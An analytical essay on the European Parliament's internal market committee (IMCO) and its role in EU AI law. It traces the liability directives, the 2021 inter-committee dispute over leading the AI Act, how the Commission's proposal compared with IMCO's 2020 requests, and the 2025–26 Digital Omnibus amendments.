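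Committee members exempted free open-source software and extended the liability period for symptoms that are slow to emerge from 20 years to 30, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Better protection for consumers against damages by defective products*. Online platforms can be liable for defective products under certain conditions, as Commissioner Henna Virkkunen explains in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*. IMCO had argued in 2020 that the old directive already covered marketplaces acting as importers or suppliers. The new directive applies from late 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

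IMCO deserves only part of the credit for these changes. The Commission's experts had reported on liability for AI in 2019, and the Commission had said that changes might be needed before Hahn wrote her draft. The 2020 opinion shows that IMCO supported this direction early.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which was much milder than the strict regime Parliament had requested. Liability would still depend on fault, but courts could order companies to disclose evidence and could sometimes presume that the fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal. IMCO continued to work on its opinion for JURI, and on 20 May it voted by 32 to 15 to reject the directive, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*.

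Kosma Złotowski of the conservative ECR group, who drafted the opinion, wanted to see the full effect of the new Product Liability Directive before adding more legislation. Hahn agreed. She called the AI directive "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic" and said that current law covered every known case, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

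Hahn's position had changed little since 2020, when she preferred updating product liability law and was cautious about adding a separate regime. By 2025 the EU had made that update. But the committee's position had hardened. In 2020 it was willing to have the Commission assess strict liability, and nobody voted against the opinion. In 2025 it rejected a weaker measure in a vote that split left and right, as Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads* reports. The 2024 elections had also changed the committee's membership, which may explain some of the difference.

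Hahn's claim that existing law covered every known case is open to doubt. Under the new Product Liability Directive, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination. Someone wrongly rejected for a job because of biased software would have to rely on other laws, and the AI Liability Directive might have made it easier for her to obtain evidence. IMCO had not dealt with this gap in 2020 either, because its opinion was mainly about defective products.

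The Commission went ahead and withdrew the directive. A study for Parliament has since recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with exceptions for events beyond anyone's control and possibly for reckless behaviour by the victim, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. Parliament had requested a similar regime in October 2020, while IMCO had only wanted the Commission to assess one.

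## Did the early work help IMCO claim the lead on the AI Act?

IMCO led Parliament's work on the AI Act jointly with LIBE, but IMCO's 2020 texts probably did little to secure that role. The Commission had based the proposal largely on product law, which was already IMCO's responsibility. JURI had done more on AI in 2020 than IMCO, yet it did not get the share of the lead that the committee chairs had recommended for it.

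### Five committees and one bill

In May 2021, a month after the proposal, Parliament adopted an IMCO-led report on the digital single market and AI for consumers. The vote was 571 to 17, with 105 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Digital future of Europe*. In the report, Parliament said that consumers need a clear and predictable legal framework for products that malfunction, according to Parltrack's summary. IMCO and Parliament's special committee on AI also questioned Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, about the proposal. Many members asked about transparency, safety and human oversight, IEU Monitoring reports.

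Parliament referred the AI Act to IMCO on 8 June. JURI and ITRE challenged IMCO's lead, LIBE asked to share it, and CULT asked for associated status. The European Parliament's *Zápisnica* (2021), the Slovak version of IMCO's minutes for 11 October, records that IMCO's chair, Anna Cavazzini, wrote to the head of the Conference of Committee Chairs, asking for IMCO to keep the lead and offering the other committees ordinary opinions or associated status. It also records that the chairs met online on 29 September without finding a solution, and that on 8 October the Conference recommended that IMCO and JURI lead together.

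Six days later, Table.Media's news report *AI regulation* (2021) said the attempted settlement seemed to have revived the conflict. On 1 December the Conference of Presidents replaced JURI with LIBE, according to the European Parliament's minutes of IMCO's January 2022 meeting.

| Committee | What it wanted | Committee chairs, 8 October | Conference of Presidents, 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO | To keep the lead | Joint lead with JURI | Joint lead with LIBE |
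| JURI | To take the lead from IMCO | Joint lead with IMCO | Associated, with exclusive and shared competences ("Rule 57+") |
| LIBE | A joint lead | Associated, with shared competences | Joint lead with IMCO |
| ITRE | To take the lead from IMCO | Associated, with exclusive and shared competences | As recommended |
| CULT | Associated status | Associated, with shared competences | As recommended |

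Parliament's rules contain no "Rule 57+". Committees used a plus sign to mean cooperation beyond what a rule required. In another dispute that winter, for example, "Rule 56+" meant an ordinary opinion whose author could also attend the lead committee's working meetings.

A chart by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *KI-VO* (2023), shows which articles the associated committees controlled. JURI had exclusive competence over the information supplied with high-risk systems, human oversight, the duty to disclose certain uses of AI, and voluntary codes of conduct. ITRE had accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as well as help for small companies. CULT had a say in which systems counted as high-risk. Under the rules on associated committees, IMCO and LIBE had to accept JURI's amendments on human oversight without a vote.

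Axel Voss, who had written JURI's 2020 liability report, was still unhappy. He would have preferred his own committee to lead, according to *Highlights from the Past Week*, a newsletter from the German internet industry association eco. The European Parliament's *Protokol* (2022), the Danish version of JURI's January minutes, records that JURI then chose him to write its opinion on the Act.

IMCO and LIBE held their first joint debate on 25 January 2022, nine months after the proposal. The dispute had prevented an earlier start, according to Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022). That autumn, Parliament considered new ways to avoid such conflicts, and Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) opens with the AI Act as an example.

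### Why did IMCO keep a share of the lead?

IMCO's minutes record what each committee asked for but not the arguments in Cavazzini's letter, so it is unclear from them whether she relied on IMCO's earlier texts. She could have, since those texts gave the committee a reasonable claim to know the subject.

IMCO also had members who had worked on those texts. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who became IMCO's rapporteur for the AI Act, had spoken in the February 2020 debate and voted for IMCO's opinion on ethics that July. His experience may well have helped him get the post, but whether the early work helped IMCO get the lead is a separate question.

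Other committees had experienced people too. Ibán García del Blanco, who wrote the 2020 ethics report, spoke in JURI's first debate on Voss's opinion. Benifei attended that meeting as a substitute member of JURI. CULT's rapporteur was Marcel Kolaja, according to the minutes of a joint hearing in March (European Parliament, 2022). He had helped to shape IMCO's liability opinion in 2020, so IMCO's experience had spread to at least one of its rivals.

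If Parliament had chosen the lead committee based on earlier work on AI, JURI would have had the best claim. It had led on robotics, ethics and liability, while IMCO had only advised. In the memorandum attached to the AI Act proposal, the Commission wrote that it had taken JURI's ethics resolution into account. The committee chairs may have had this record in mind when they recommended JURI as joint lead committee, but the Conference of Presidents gave that role to LIBE.

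IMCO's remit explains its own position more simply, since the committee would have been the obvious choice for the bill even if it had written nothing about AI. The proposal's main legal basis was Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws to support the internal market. Most of the bill set conditions for putting AI systems on sale, including technical standards, checks before sale and market surveillance.

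IMCO's other disputes in 2021 support this explanation. The October minutes list six conflicts with other committees, so a challenge to IMCO's lead was not unusual. The employment committee wanted associated status on a new machinery law, and the economic affairs committee wanted to take over a law on consumer credit. In both cases the committee chairs recommended that IMCO keep the lead and that the other committee give an ordinary opinion. The Conference of Presidents agreed on 25 November, according to the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2021), the Danish version of IMCO's December minutes. IMCO kept both files without earlier work on them comparable to its work on AI, though they were also easier cases because machinery and consumer credit were closer to the centre of its remit.

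The proposal's subject matter also helps explain LIBE's gain. The proposal had a second legal basis, Article 16, which concerns personal data, because it restricted police use of facial recognition in public places. Its list of high-risk uses included policing, migration and the courts, all of which mattered to LIBE. On 6 October 2021, two days before the committee chairs made their recommendation, Parliament also adopted LIBE's report on AI in criminal law, which called for a ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces. Earlier work may therefore have helped LIBE, even if it did not help JURI.

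Party politics may have mattered too, because the leaders of the political groups made the decision. Their decision paired Benifei with Dragoş Tudorache of the liberal Renew group, who chaired the special committee on AI. A joint lead with JURI would probably have made Voss, of the centre-right EPP, the other rapporteur. The leaders of the Socialist and Renew groups therefore had an obvious reason to prefer LIBE, but it is only a guess that they acted on it. A few days before the decision, a commentator for Table.Media (2021) wrote that expertise often does not come first when Parliament decides who negotiates a law, because a report brings profile and power.

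The division of articles is further evidence that the early work did not help IMCO claim the lead. Human oversight and telling people about AI were central to IMCO's February 2020 resolution and its opinion on ethics. If Parliament had divided the bill according to committees' earlier work, IMCO would have had a good claim to the articles on these subjects, but JURI received exclusive competence over them.

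The two rapporteurs did not mention the 2020 texts when they introduced their work in the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). Benifei said he wanted to protect "citizens and consumers" and help small companies. This was consistent with IMCO's earlier positions, but almost any IMCO rapporteur would have said the same about the bill.

### What the Commission's proposal had in common with IMCO's requests

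The Commission's proposal matched much of what IMCO had asked for on products and enforcement, but far less of what it had asked for on individual rights. Most of the matching points had already appeared in the White Paper of February 2020, almost five months before IMCO approved its opinion on ethics.

| IMCO's request in July 2020 | White Paper, February 2020 | Proposal, April 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
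| Risk classes with gradually increasing duties | High-risk systems and all others | Banned uses, high-risk systems, disclosure duties for some systems and voluntary codes for the rest | Partly matched |
| Product-law duties and conformity checks | Checks before sale, building on those for existing products | Checks before sale and duties for providers, importers and distributors | Matched |
| Access for authorities to documentation, algorithms and data | Records, and in some cases data sets, available for inspection | Access to documentation and data sets, and to source code where necessary | Matched |
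| A European board of national authorities | A framework for cooperation between national authorities | A European Artificial Intelligence Board | Matched |
| Human power to overrule all automated decisions | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Partly matched |
| A right to know about a system and how it produces results | Notice to people who are dealing with AI | Notice to people who are dealing with AI, with exceptions | Partly matched |
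| A right to contest results and obtain impartial human review | Judicial redress, in general terms | None | Absent |
| Collective redress | None | None | Absent |
| A right to switch off or limit personalisation "where possible" | None | None | Absent |

The Commission's proposal matched IMCO's early work most closely on product law. IMCO had wanted the New Legislative Framework to apply to products with embedded AI, and the Commission extended much the same system to software sold on its own. A company selling recruitment software would have to document it, check that it met the requirements and put a CE mark on it, as a toy manufacturer does. For most software on the high-risk list, the company could do this check itself.

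The Commission's method for classifying risk was closer to JURI's than to IMCO's. It listed high-risk uses and added AI that served as a safety component in certain regulated products. The list included software that decides who receives housing benefit, so that software would have faced strict duties, as IMCO wanted. The list did not cover a booking site's pricing software. A talking doll would usually not have counted as high-risk either, because its conversation is not a safety component and most toys do not need an independent check before sale.

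Parliament's firmest request in February 2020 was for new product safety rules. The Commission responded outside the AI Act, with a new machinery law that it proposed on the same day as the Act, 21 April 2021. IMCO can hardly take credit for this, because its members had been expecting such a proposal since 2019.

The missing remedies mattered most to people affected by a system's decisions. Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application. The 2021 proposal would have classed the software as high-risk and required its provider to test it and design it so that a person could overrule it, but would have given the woman no way to complain, ask for an explanation or have the decision reviewed.

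The final Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, fills some of these gaps. The bank must tell her that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist the decision. She can ask the bank to explain the system's role, and she can complain to a market surveillance authority if she believes someone has broken the Act. The Act also amended the EU's directive on representative actions so that consumer organisations can bring collective cases over breaches. It still gives her no general right to a human review, though the GDPR may give her one if the decision was fully automated. The Act also omits IMCO's proposed right to limit personalisation.

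Parliament's negotiators had pressed for remedies, and IMCO's members helped write that position directly because their committee was a joint lead. The Council's version of the bill also allowed complaints from users, according to a European Parliament summary. Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

By then the joint committees had gone well beyond IMCO's 2020 work. They wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places and emotion recognition at work and in schools, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of their report. They also exempted open-source AI components, for which IMCO had shown some sympathy in its liability opinion.

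### The dispute over amending the Act

JURI continued to seek a larger role after the Act became law. In October 2024 it asked to join the group of members who monitor how the Act works in practice, according to *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group* (Kroet, 2024). A new dispute over the lead began a year later, after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify and postpone parts of the Act.

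Parliament planned to give the bill to IMCO and LIBE. Two committees had challenged the plan by 4 December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU parliamentary committees challenge process for AI law amendments*). Parliament confirmed the original arrangement less than two weeks later (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*). The 2021 dispute had taken almost six months from IMCO's referral to the final decision. IMCO and LIBE could now point to the AI Act, a much stronger precedent than an opinion or a non-binding resolution.

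IMCO chose Arba Kokalari of the EPP as its rapporteur and LIBE chose Michael McNamara of Renew, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). Several people from 2020 returned as shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill for their political groups. Benifei and Svenja Hahn, who wrote IMCO's liability opinion, were shadow rapporteurs in IMCO. Voss was one in LIBE, which had taken JURI's place in 2021, as Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* reports. JURI gave an opinion.

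The bill also reopened the question of how the AI Act should fit with product law, a question that had taken up much of IMCO's effort in 2020. Parliament's negotiating position of March 2026 allowed lighter duties under the Act for products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and radio equipment, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The text Parliament later agreed with the Council lets the Commission limit specific duties where product law gives equivalent protection.

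That text, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also narrows the meaning of "safety component". In a robotic lawnmower, software meant to stop the blades when a child approaches would still count, but software that only plans an efficient route would not. The text also adds a ban aimed at AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

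Parliament and the Council reached their agreement on 7 May 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reports that IMCO and LIBE approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. The full Parliament approved it on 16 June. The Council still had to give its formal approval, which its representative had promised in a letter of 13 May.
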